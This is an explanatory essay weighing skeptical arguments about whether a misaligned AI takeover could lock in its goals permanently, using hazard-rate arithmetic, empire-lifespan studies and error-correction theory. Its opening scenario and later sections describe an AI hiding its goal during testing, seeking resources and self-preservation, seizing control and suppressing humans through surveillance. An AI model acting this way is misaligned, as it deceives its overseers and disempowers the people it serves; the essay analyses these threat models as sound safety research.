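# Could a Misaligned AI Lock-in Last Forever? The Skeptical Arguments

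## What would it mean for a misaligned AI lock-in to be permanent?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. A lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future, here the goals of those in power, is very unlikely to leave a narrow range. The feared outcome is that a misaligned AI takes control of the world and its goals stay in force for millions of years or longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue more broadly that a burst of AI-driven progress, despite the upheaval, could let regimes entrench themselves and last an extremely long time. Skeptics doubt that any ruler, human or artificial, could hold power for so long. The two camps often mean different things by "permanent", and they do not always mean the same thing by what would last.

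### A scenario

Suppose a company trains an AI system to do mathematics and rewards it for every new theorem that a proof checker accepts. Training leaves the system with its own goal of proving and storing as many theorems as possible. It behaves well in testing, because the company would never deploy a system that looked dangerous. The company puts it in charge of research, then of data centers and factories, and other firms and governments install copies. Within a few years the copies control so much of the economy and the armed forces that no human institution can overrule them. They turn mines, power stations and eventually other planets into hardware for proving theorems. Some people survive on land the copies don't yet need, but they have no say in what happens next.

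*Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 post by the founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, describes familiar early steps toward lock-in. In its account, an AI system seeks resources and its own preservation because these help with almost any objective, appears cooperative during evaluation, and entrenches itself once it has enough autonomy. The post treats an AI takeover with long-term human disempowerment as a lock-in by definition. This assumes that the disempowerment would last, which is what skeptics dispute. The post also counts a few centuries as long enough, a standard that some past dynasties would meet.

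### Competing definitions

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change". A lock-in is then permanent if nobody can ever undo it, but it is hard to decide whose ability to undo it should count. In the theorem scenario, the surviving humans can't change anything, while the copies could rewrite their goal tomorrow but have no reason to.

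Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) rejected Ord's wording in *AGI and lock-in*, roughly because it requires deciding which entities have which options, which is hard when someone has built the entities to dislike certain changes. They defined lock-in in terms of prediction instead. A feature of the future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. "Global value lock-in" occurs when the values of all powerful actors shrink to a narrow subset and are very unlikely to leave it.

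On this account, a permanent value lock-in lasts until the civilization ends. But Finnveden and colleagues also apply the term to lock-ins that end sooner, if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. One of their examples ends after a billion years, when Earth's descendants meet aliens. They admit that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and remains open to changing its mind. This hardly matters for a takeover by a theorem-proving AI, which involves no such reflection.

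MacAskill, writing for the research organization Forethought, calls their definition the best available but still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. There is no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the phrase in the title, which covers effects that meet three conditions: they could easily not have happened, their expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilization's, and they change how good we should expect the far future to be. Whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might be such an effect, even if the winner's form of government later changed radically.

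The definitions give different answers if the theorem-provers' regime breaks up after, say, 10,000 years and the copies split into factions with new goals, none of which has any place for humans. The original regime then fails Ord's test, because something changed it. The value lock-in has also ended if the new goals fall outside the range that the well-informed observer expected. The takeover may still pass MacAskill's test, because it put AI systems in charge in place of humans, and that could matter for as long as civilization lasts. MacAskill points out that this requires a further premise, that a civilization run by AI would be worse than one run by humans.

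### Rulers, goals and losses

The ruling system, its goals and the loss to humanity could each end at a different time. The "ruling system" here means the particular set of AI systems, machines and chains of command that holds power.

In the scenario, the copies might design a better theorem-prover after a century, hand everything over to it and shut themselves down. The goal would then outlast the first rulers. The copies could also stay in charge but learn so much that their notion of a theorem shifts, until they are filling planets with something no mathematician would recognize. The economist Robin Hanson (2022) observes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that human institutions such as firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but that their values often change greatly. This is evidence against lasting goals, though it doesn't show that the institutions themselves fall.

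Common definitions of lock-in don't separate the persistence of values from the persistence of whoever holds power. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses the term for key things about society staying in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, and the examples include both who is in power and which ideologies dominate. MacAskill, by contrast, considers the persistence of values much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime.

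Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and of any realistic means of restoring it. They distinguish this from extinction and irreversible collapse, and people could live through it in material comfort. Disempowerment could be permanent in this sense even if the AI rulers or their goals changed. If a rival AI with an equally alien goal overthrew the theorem-provers, the humans on their leftover land would be no closer to power. Showing that an AI's goals would drift therefore doesn't show that humans would regain influence.

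### The hazard rate

Most disputes about how long a lock-in would last are disputes about its hazard rate, the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted until then. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) uses the same idea in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* to ask how long any deliberate improvement to the future would survive. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, Tarsney calls the threats to such an improvement "exogenous nullifying events", meaning outside events that cancel the difference someone made.

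If the lock-in has a constant probability *r* of ending each year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, or about e^(−*rt*) when *r* is small. The mean duration is about 1/*r* years. However small *r* is, the chance of survival approaches zero as *t* grows, so the lock-in is certain to end eventually.

If the theorem-provers have a one-in-a-million chance of losing power each year, they rule for a million years on average. Their chance of lasting a billion years is e^(−1000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. To have even odds of lasting that long, they would need to reduce the annual risk to about one in 1.4 billion. Skeptics therefore need only a small, steady source of failure, because even a tiny constant risk adds up over long periods.

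A falling rate behaves differently. Ord worked through the arithmetic for humanity's own survival, in a passage that *What is existential security?* quotes, and it carries over to a regime we would rather see fail. At a constant 1% per century, the mean time to failure is 100 centuries. If the risk instead drops by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never failing is about 90%. If it halves each century, the calculation is

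(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.0025) × … ≈ 0.98,

so the regime has about a 98% chance of never failing at all. What decides the matter is the sum of the risks. Halving from 1% gives a total of 2%, however many centuries pass. When the sum is finite, and no single century brings certain failure, there is a real chance of no end. When it grows without limit, an end is certain.

Ord argues that the rate would fall because some precautions reduce the risk in many later centuries at once, and because a civilization may run out of new technologies that could endanger it. MacAskill describes a version of this called "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40. If each stage carried a 1% chance of failure, 27 stages would cover a billion years, and the government would have about a 76% chance of surviving them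 all. It would still be certain to fail eventually if the stages continued without limit, because each would carry the same 1% risk.

These calculations also treat the rate as known, but nobody knows it. Someone who is 90% confident that the rate is one in a million per year, and 10% confident that it is one in a trillion, should put the chance of a billion-year lock-in at about 10%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate. A figure like e^(−1000) requires near-total confidence in the higher rate.

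### How long is long enough

Physics limits how long any civilization can last, good or bad. Finnveden and colleagues list the eventual end of accessible resources, which the second law of thermodynamics predicts, among the main limits on how long an institution could remain stable. Tarsney mentions speculative cosmologies in which a civilization might pass itself on from one cycle of the universe to the next, but cautiously assumes that there is a last date. If so, no civilization can last literally forever, and the useful question is whether a lock-in would last for most of the time that matters.

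Whether a lock-in counts as permanent depends heavily on how long life could last. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years, while life in space could plausibly continue for trillions. A lock-in of ten million years would fill at most 1% of the time left on Earth and a hundred-thousandth of a single trillion years. If the time is finite, the yearly risk of the lock-in ending also doesn't have to keep falling forever. In an example from *What is existential security?*, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

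### What skeptics might be claiming

"It would not last" can be a stronger or weaker claim. The strongest version is that permanence is impossible because, whatever the ruler does, some cause of failure keeps the hazard rate from falling fast enough. This contradicts Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions and plausibly trillions of years. To prove permanence impossible, a skeptic would need to identify a cause of failure that no precaution can prevent. Finnveden and colleagues have not proved the opposite either, and concede that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

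A more modest skeptic says that permanence is possible but unlikely. This is compatible with much of *AGI and lock-in*, which addresses whether lock-in is feasible and says little about how likely it is. Leaving aside alien civilizations, the paper concludes that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. It also declines to discuss whether stable institutions could exist after an AI takeover, and considers institutions whose builders have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. A misaligned system might lack that skill when it builds its own successors, so someone could accept the paper's whole argument and still doubt that the theorem-provers would last. Most of Hanson's case also supports this modest view. He argues that immortality does not guarantee stable values, that software decays with age, and that a single AI is unlikely to race so far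 ahead that it takes over the world.

The weakest claim is that a lock-in would be shorter than suggested, and its importance depends almost entirely on how much shorter. Hanson also makes this claim, arguing that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". This concedes little, because Finnveden and colleagues already count a billion-year lock-in. A skeptic who expects the theorem-provers to collapse within 500 years also thinks the duration is overstated, but that collapse would leave almost the entire future open.

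Skeptics propose four ways a lock-in could erode. Errors from faulty hardware and aging software could accumulate until the system can no longer govern or repair itself. Its goals could change as AI systems learn about the world and build successors. Rivals or breakaway copies that put growth ahead of the original goal could outcompete it. And an unforeseen problem could defeat an AI that cannot revise its goal in response.

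## Why might AI rule outlast every past regime?

The simplest objection to a permanent lock-in comes from history. Many rulers have wanted to hold power forever, and none has come close. The longest-lived empires on record lasted about 2,000 years, so a million-year lock-in would have to last 500 times as long.

### How long empires and rulers have lasted

In 2011 the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analyzed the lifespans of 41 ancient empires and found a mean of about 220 years. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data, which range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran. The lifespans roughly fit an exponential distribution, so an empire that had stood for two centuries was about as likely to fall in the next decade as one that had stood for twenty years.

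*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) applied the same analysis to 168 empires from the last five millennia. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and their median 210, and an exponential curve again fits well. If each empire had a constant one in 298 risk of ending each year, about six of the 168 would have lasted more than a thousand years, and five did. Ciliberti's statistical test found no significant departure from the curve. But the curve's mean was estimated from the same data, which makes this kind of test less likely to detect a departure, so it could have missed a modest change in risk with age.

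Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, did find such a change in a larger sample of 324 premodern states, using methods from research on human mortality. The risk of a state ending rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off, so a few states survived for millennia. An article in Resilience adds that the risk stayed high after leveling off, and that the pattern appeared in both of the study's databases. By contrast, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

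Which study is right hardly matters for lock-in. A regime can last indefinitely only if its hazard rate keeps falling, and neither study found that states became safer as they aged. At Ciliberti's constant rate, an empire's chance of lasting a million years is about one in 10^1457. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, however long an emperor had already ruled.

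One problem with relying on these numbers is that historians don't agree on what counts as an end. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes a database of more than 440 states and warns that an "end" in it may be the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or just a new ruling elite. The dates can also be uncertain. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and around 2,000 in Ciliberti's, while Kemp left it out, along with 29 other polities whose statehood or dates were too unclear.

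The lifespan of a state is also a poor measure of the lifespan of its values. Confucian ideals outlived many Chinese dynasties, so a table of dynasties understates how long values can last. It can also overstate this, because a society that survives by reinventing itself has not locked in its values. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told the University of Exeter that some past societies pulled through crises and lived much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

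Finally, a sample of this size can't rule out rare exceptions. If one empire in a hundred never fell, a random sample of 168 would still include none of them about 18% of the time. This limitation is small, but it matters when the worry is about one unusual regime rather than the average one.

### Tomasik's argument from typicality

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, raises a similar doubt by looking further back in history. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that can do science. It notices that mammals' tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out, and might expect the trend to continue forever. Humans who project their moral trends into the distant future may be making the same mistake. Tomasik expects our descendants' values to differ from ours as much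 as ours differ from those of early mammals.

The analogy rests on what Tomasik calls a generalized Copernican principle. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and it would be very surprising if, of all the creatures that ever lived, those of the 21st century happened to be the ones whose values lasted for billions more. People who believe they live at the moment when values become fixed may be wrong for the same reason that almost everyone who believes they are the smartest person alive is wrong.

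Tomasik's argument is about human values, but it applies equally to a misaligned AI built this century, since its goals would also be a product of our time. The argument is a reason to start out skeptical, but how much weight it deserves after that depends on whether this century is unusual. If goals can only become fixed once someone builds minds that can be copied exactly, then no creature of the past could have fixed its goals, and the relevant comparison is with the few generations that live around that invention. Tomasik accepts part of this, noting that humans can't copy themselves or return to an earlier state of their brains, which partly explains why institutions have failed to preserve traditional values.

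Tomasik also describes how a long history of change could end in permanence. A golf ball may roll around for a long time, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there until something knocks it out. MacAskill makes the same point with a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then settles. If each century brought a 1% chance of falling into some permanent state, the chance of having done so would reach about 63% after 100 centuries. This makes it likely that something locks in eventually, but not that the first regime to try will succeed. The theorem-proving AI of the earlier scenario could try and fail.

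### Why past regimes fell

The fall of past regimes is weak evidence about AI rule if they fell for reasons that AI would remove. Finnveden and colleagues examine four common causes: outside intervention, aging and death, new technology that favors new values, and internal rebellion. They don't claim that the list is complete.

A government that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders to defeat or change it. Outsiders ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also change a regime without defeating it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier, and note that Japan had almost eliminated guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853.

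No past state has been without competitors. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, estimates that the effective number of separate political entities, weighted by area, has fallen over 5,000 years from close to a million to 24, so every empire in the lifespan studies had neighbors. Ciliberti suggests that the hazard rate is constant because competitors keep adapting too, which leaves an old empire no safer than a young one. If so, we can infer very little from the rate about a regime without competitors.

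The evidence on aging gives less support to those who expect a stable AI regime. A dictator's death starts a struggle over succession, which Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* that Caplan has also put the chance that an unaging Stalin would still rule Russia at 80%. Anders Sandberg, the Oxford researcher they interviewed, disagrees. He fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power, then used it to simulate rulers who never age. On average, not aging added only four years to a reign of roughly 12. Few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the people around them.

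Finnveden and colleagues themselves cite Sandberg's estimate as evidence that the effect of aging may be small. On the rough assumption that the risks from aging and from everything else are constant and add up, a mean rule of 12 years would correspond to an annual risk of losing power of about 8.3%, and a mean of 16 years without aging to about 6.3%. Aging would then account for only a quarter of the risk. An unaging dictator who hoped for a million years in power would still have to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of more than 60,000. So freedom from aging does little by itself to prolong an AI's rule, which depends almost entirely on whether the AI can trust the systems that carry out its orders.

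Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into two kinds. In the first, the army or the police turn on the ruler or stand aside. This kind would disappear if AI systems that share the regime's goal did the work of soldiers, police and officials. MacAskill illustrates this by imagining Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. In the second kind, the population wins even though the regime's supporters resist. A large enough gap in power between the regime and the population would prevent that.

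Copies of Stalin might still fight each other for power. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people partly want things for themselves, so two Stalins might both want to be in charge. Copies of the theorem-prover would avoid this problem if each wanted theorems to exist and didn't care who proved them. But if training left each copy wanting to prove the most theorems itself, they would be rivals from the start.

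Technology is the remaining cause of change. Agriculture gathered people into larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues argue that technology would stop causing such changes at technological maturity, when nearly every useful technology has been discovered. New inventions might stop threatening a dominant faction even earlier, because it could adopt them before a weak rival could use them to win.

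Technological maturity would arrive late, though, and an AI takeover would probably happen during the fastest technological change in history. Finnveden and colleagues themselves observe that faster thinking would speed up the social processes and inventions that cause wars and shifts in power. If an AI society did everything a thousand times faster than ours and its politics were otherwise as unstable as ours, a typical imperial lifetime, which Ciliberti puts at 298 years, would pass in less than four months. A regime that lasted a calendar century would have survived the equivalent of hundreds of such lifetimes. In that case, the early years would be a severe test, and surviving them would be much better evidence of stability than a human dynasty's century in power.

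### The factor that is hardest to remove

Karnofsky has a similar list with six entries. Five of them look easy to weaken with advanced technology:

- **Aging and death**, which force a ruler to hand over power.
- **Other changes in the population**, mainly the replacement of one generation by the next.
- **Chaos**, by which Karnofsky means that governments can monitor and control only a little of what happens in their territory.
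- **Natural events**, such as shifts in climate or shortages of resources.
- **The search for improvement**, since most modern governments answer to voters and want to make their lives better.

Karnofsky mostly discusses societies of digital people and mentions misaligned AI only as a case to which the same points could apply. The list would be even shorter for the theorem-provers. They have no voters or children, and a famine among the surviving humans would not affect how many theorems they produce.

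The sixth entry is competition between societies, which Karnofsky considers the most likely to remain under AI rule. A government with complete control at home is still open to attack from outside, and better technology helps attackers as well as defenders. Because hazard rates add, this risk alone would limit a regime's lifespan even if AI removed all the others. If rivals caused only a tenth of the risk that past empires faced, and AI removed the rest, the mean lifespan would rise from about 300 years to about 3,000, which is still far short of a million.

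Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first developer of AI that automates research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and use it to take over. The major powers, aware of this danger, could make an enforceable agreement to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space could be easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky concludes only that military rivalry might or might not last, which leaves open the one factor on which the rest of the argument depends. Rivals could also emerge inside the regime if some copies broke away, but Karnofsky lists only outside threats.

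### The positive case for stability

Even if AI removed the old causes of collapse, new ones might replace them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore also offer a three-step positive argument that an AI regime could last.

The first step is to preserve the regime's goal. Written texts do this badly. Nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created, because they recorded too little of their views. An AI regime could store an entire mind that understands the goal and can answer questions about it. If AIs whose goal was to prove theorems one day met an exotic system of logic and couldn't agree whether its results counted as theorems, they could start up a stored copy of the original AI and ask it. Many copies in many places, with error correction to repair damage, would protect this record from anything short of a global catastrophe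 or deliberate destruction.

Second, the regime has to act on the goal faithfully. AI systems must learn to be useful, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could frequently reset its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and settle doubtful cases by a vote among copies with different backgrounds. A very cautious regime could ban philosophy, or even halt technological progress, so that its systems would rarely encounter anything that might change their goals.

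The third step is to prevent disruption once there is a "dominant institution", a single power with uncontested military and economic superiority. Natural disasters would threaten it very little. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying humanity or its civilization. If that rate stayed constant, civilization would survive natural events for about a million years on average. An AI civilization should be more resilient than a human one, because it couldn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power during the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

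Whether an AI regime could suppress human resistance depends on the cost of surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme measure, in which a separate AI system watches each person at all times. They note that in 2022 anyone could rent eight advanced chips, with about the computing speed of a human brain or more, for $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and AI could make the world far richer. Less surveillance could also be enough, since the regime might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for space without permission. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain here about hacking, which might do more damage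 in a world with one center of power than in a world with many.

They regard the first and third steps as solid but are less certain of the second, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Overall, they are most confident about a civilization that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely and so avoid most of the experiences that might change its values. They put the probability that a society could stay stable for a trillion years at 20% or more. The earlier "more likely than not" applies only if there are no alien civilizations, which they consider the most likely thing to disrupt a lock-in over a trillion years.

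These figures concern only what is feasible, and the confident claim about millions of years relies on the AI staying on Earth with stagnant technology, which many misaligned AIs would refuse to do. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible would have to develop new technology and send copies of itself to distant places, because nearly all the material it could turn into hardware is beyond Earth. Both steps add risks that a stagnant regime would avoid. An AI that only wanted to keep one machine running undisturbed could take the safer course.

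### Securing power in stages

A regime wouldn't need all these safeguards at the start. It could aim for "lock-in escape velocity", where each period of secure rule gives it enough time to secure a longer one. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for a permanent lock-in.

Finnveden and colleagues had described a similar process and argued that it makes lock-in easier to begin. The rulers can spread the work over centuries, learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and decide later which values to fix. A misaligned AI that doesn't know how to build trustworthy successors could rely on copies of itself while it spends its first secure decades learning how.

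Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years, each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and every stage carries the same probability *q* of failure. After *n* stages, the regime has lasted 10 × (2^*n* − 1) years, and its chance of surviving that long is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance falls slowly over time because each doubling of the regime's age adds only about one stage. Seventeen stages cover a million years. With a 10% risk per stage, the regime has about a 17% chance of lasting that long, compared with one in 10^1457 for an empire with Ciliberti's constant rate. With a 50% risk per stage, the chance is about one in 130,000. The argument therefore works only if each stage is fairly safe and the regime keeps halving its failure rate for as long as it rules.

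The lifespan studies are direct evidence against this process in the past. On average, an empire was no safer after 300 years than at the start, even though it had had all that time to make itself safer. Dictators do somewhat better. Sandberg found that their risk of losing power is high at first and then declines as they eliminate their competitors, which looks like the first stage of MacAskill's process. The risk later slowly rises again, partly because they age. An AI would not age, but aging explains only part of the rise, and nobody has identified how much of the rest an AI would escape.

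MacAskill offers the United States as a possible case of early success. Its founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have persisted in modified form for 250 years while the country gained power. If the United States leads the development of superintelligence and builds AI institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the far future. The example is speculative, and the changes to the founders' values weaken it considerably. The 250 years is also shorter than the mean lifespan of Ciliberti's empires.

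### Immortality without stability

Hanson objects that defenders of lock-in infer too much from immortality. Firms, cities, nations and software have no fixed lifespan, and all of them change. Hanson adds that immortality doesn't produce a single ruler either. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. A world of many immortal AI systems with changing goals is easy to imagine, so the case for lock-in needs separate reasons to expect stable values and a takeover. Hanson thinks that only a runaway AI might take over, and considers that scenario unlikely.

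The objection works against arguments that go directly from "AI systems don't die" to "their values won't change". Sandberg's estimate also supports it, since removing death barely lengthened the simulated dictatorships. The objection is weaker against the three-step argument above, which relies on exact copying. A firm has no stored version of its founders to consult when its managers disagree about its purpose. MacAskill imagines an AI that enforces a constitution and can reload its original self to check whether later versions still follow it, as if the Supreme Court could consult Madison and Hamilton.

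Software is the hardest of Hanson's examples to dismiss, because it changes even though it can be copied exactly. It changes mostly because people edit it. A program untouched since 1995 is still the same program, but it may no longer run on current machines or do anything useful, so its users replace or rewrite it. An AI regime could face the same choice between an old version it trusts and a new one that works. A stored original doesn't remove this problem, but it gives the regime something to compare the new version with, which firms and cities have never had.

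### The assumption about alignment

The argument for stability was made about regimes that use aligned AI, not about rule by misaligned AI. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a regime's builders can give AI systems the goals they intend, and decline to discuss what follows a misaligned takeover. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned systems to rule the world, but they don't estimate for how long. MacAskill's version also assumes alignment, since its imagined world power begins by aligning an AI with a constitution.

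The three steps therefore hold to different degrees when the ruler is a misaligned AI. Such an AI can store its goal as well as any other ruler, because storage works the same way whatever the goal is. But alignment was supposed to secure the second step, faithful execution, and the third step depends on alignment too. Finnveden and colleagues define a dominant institution partly by its ability to produce any number of agents that reliably share its goals. The theorem-provers might have all the factories and weapons in the world and still not meet that definition. The 20% figure and the "more likely than not" claim both concern institutions that do meet it.

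Some of the reasons for optimism about alignment would also help a misaligned ruler. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant power would find alignment easier than today's developers do. It can make do with AI of roughly human ability and ban competing systems, so it has time to use slow and expensive methods. A misaligned AI that had already taken control would have the same advantages. It could also copy itself exactly, which its human makers could not do, and the copies would need no alignment because they would start with the same goals.

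Copying itself would only partly help an AI preserve its goals. Copies start out the same but then learn different things, and an AI may not know precisely what its goals are if they came from a training process that nobody fully understood. AIs in power could fill every post with copies of themselves, but they would then stay as capable as they were when they took over. Before they could trust a more capable AI, they would have to solve the alignment problem, which their makers failed to solve.

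## Would accumulating errors and decay bring the system down?

Even if the theorem-provers never build a more capable successor, they have to keep their existing machines and programs working for millions of years. Skeptics raise two objections that people often confuse. One is that the stored goal would gradually fill with errors until it meant something else, or nothing. The other is that complex working systems get worse as they adapt, even if every stored bit stays intact. Engineers have a well-understood remedy for storage errors, but nobody has an easy one for the decline of working systems.

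### How stored information survives

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens to a memory that nobody repairs. If a bit flips with probability *ε* in each period, the chance that it is correct after *s* periods is

½ + ½(1 − 2*ε*)^*s*.

The chance that a stored bit is still correct falls over time toward one half, where reading it is no better than tossing a coin. If a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, it has about a 57% chance of being correct after a million years and almost exactly a 50% chance after a billion, when the record is just noise.

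The remedy is error correction, storing information redundantly so that a system can detect and repair damage. In the simplest version, the system keeps several copies of each bit and regularly resets them all to the majority value. An error survives only if most copies flip between two repairs.

Suppose the theorem-provers' goal, including a stored mind that can interpret it, takes 10^13 bits, or a little over a terabyte. Each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly repairs. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (10^−6)² = 3 × 10^−12. Over a billion years, 10^13 bits have 10^22 opportunities to go wrong in this way, so we should expect about 3 × 10^10 uncorrected errors. More copies reduce that number very quickly:

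| Copies of each bit | Chance per bit per year that the majority is wrong | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^−12 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 10^−17 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10^−23 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10^−28 | about one in a million |

Nine copies would take up about 11 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive today, though spreading them out would be much safer. Eleven copies would be more than enough to keep the risk equally low for a trillion years.

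Plain copying also uses far more storage than necessary. Finnveden and colleagues point to the noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory about sending or storing data when some of it gets damaged. If the errors are independent and the message is long enough, some codes can make the chance of an error as small as desired while increasing storage by only a small constant factor. These codes spread the information over many bits, so the undamaged bits are enough to reconstruct the damaged ones. At the flip rate in the example, the theoretical minimum is about 0.002% extra storage, compared with 800% for nine copies. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct the codes, but the best modern ones come close to the minimum.

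These figures assume that the repairs never stop. Gács (1986), who studied reliable computing with unreliable parts, notes that stored information decays and needs active maintenance. In the nine-copy example, a gap of 1,000 years without repairs would produce about one error, a million times as many as a billion years of regular repairs. A gap of 10,000 years would produce more than 100,000. Preserving the goal therefore depends on the power stations and factories that keep the repair machinery running.

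A fixed number of copies also can't last forever, because some risk of losing them all remains every year. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) found in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* that if copies fail independently, an entity has a nonzero chance of surviving forever as long as its number of copies grows with the logarithm of time. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of destruction per year, and the regime replaces lost sites annually. It keeps two sites for the first century, three until year 1,000, four until year 10,000, and so on. The chance of losing every site is about 1% in the first century, 0.09% over the next 900 years and 0.009% over the 9,000 after that. The total never exceeds about 1.1%, and in its billionth year the regime needs only nine sites. A few extra copies can therefore provide the falling hazard rate that a permanent lock-in requires, at least for the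 loss of records.

### Computing with parts that fail

A long calculation is harder to protect than a stored file, because a mistake in one step feeds into the next. Von Neumann first considered running three identical machines and taking a majority vote, using a voting component that itself fails with probability *ε*. If each machine is wrong with probability *η*, the result is wrong with probability

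*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

When *η* is small, its square is tiny, so repeated voting holds the error rate close to *ε*. But if *ε* is one in six or more, the voting components add errors faster than voting removes them, and the error rate rises toward one half.

Applying this method throughout an arbitrary circuit roughly tripled the hardware for each further step in the calculation, so 160 steps would have required more components than von Neumann's estimate of the number of electrons in the universe. Von Neumann therefore proposed replacing every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal, and adding components that restore agreement when some wires go wrong. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 20,000 malfunctions less than once in 10^18 operations.

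Because reliability rises exponentially with the amount of hardware, the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length. Protecting a calculation of *w* operations against errors brings the total to roughly *w* log *w* operations, so going from 10^20 operations to 10^40 only doubles the overhead per operation. Finnveden and colleagues consider this manageable even for enormous calculations, and note that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that engineers rarely add this redundancy.

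Formation Research accepts this reasoning and concludes that a digital ruler could preserve its control "without error in perpetuity". That conclusion goes further than the mathematics of error correction, which applies only to records and calculations. A ruler with perfect records can still lose a war, and its goals can still change when it correctly processes new information.

### When every copy fails at once

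The results above assume that errors are mostly independent. Von Neumann called his version of this assumption unrealistic, because a component's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its environment. He also warned that a machine with feedback can perpetuate its mistakes. One of his examples is a memory element that fires on every second beat and stores information by whether it fires on odd or even beats. If it misfires once, it switches to the wrong pattern and stays in it until the next mistake.

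A correlated failure is a fault that strikes many copies at once, so that redundancy doesn't help. Suppose that, in addition to the independent errors in the storage example, there is a one-in-a-billion chance each year of a fault that corrupts every copy. The chance that it strikes at least once in a billion years is

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 63%,

whether the regime keeps nine copies or nine million. To lower this to 1%, the regime would have to make the fault itself about a hundred times rarer.

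Local disasters are unlikely to cause this if the copies are far apart. Finnveden and colleagues add that events that cause many errors at once tend to be noticeable, so the regime could replace a damaged site before losing the others.

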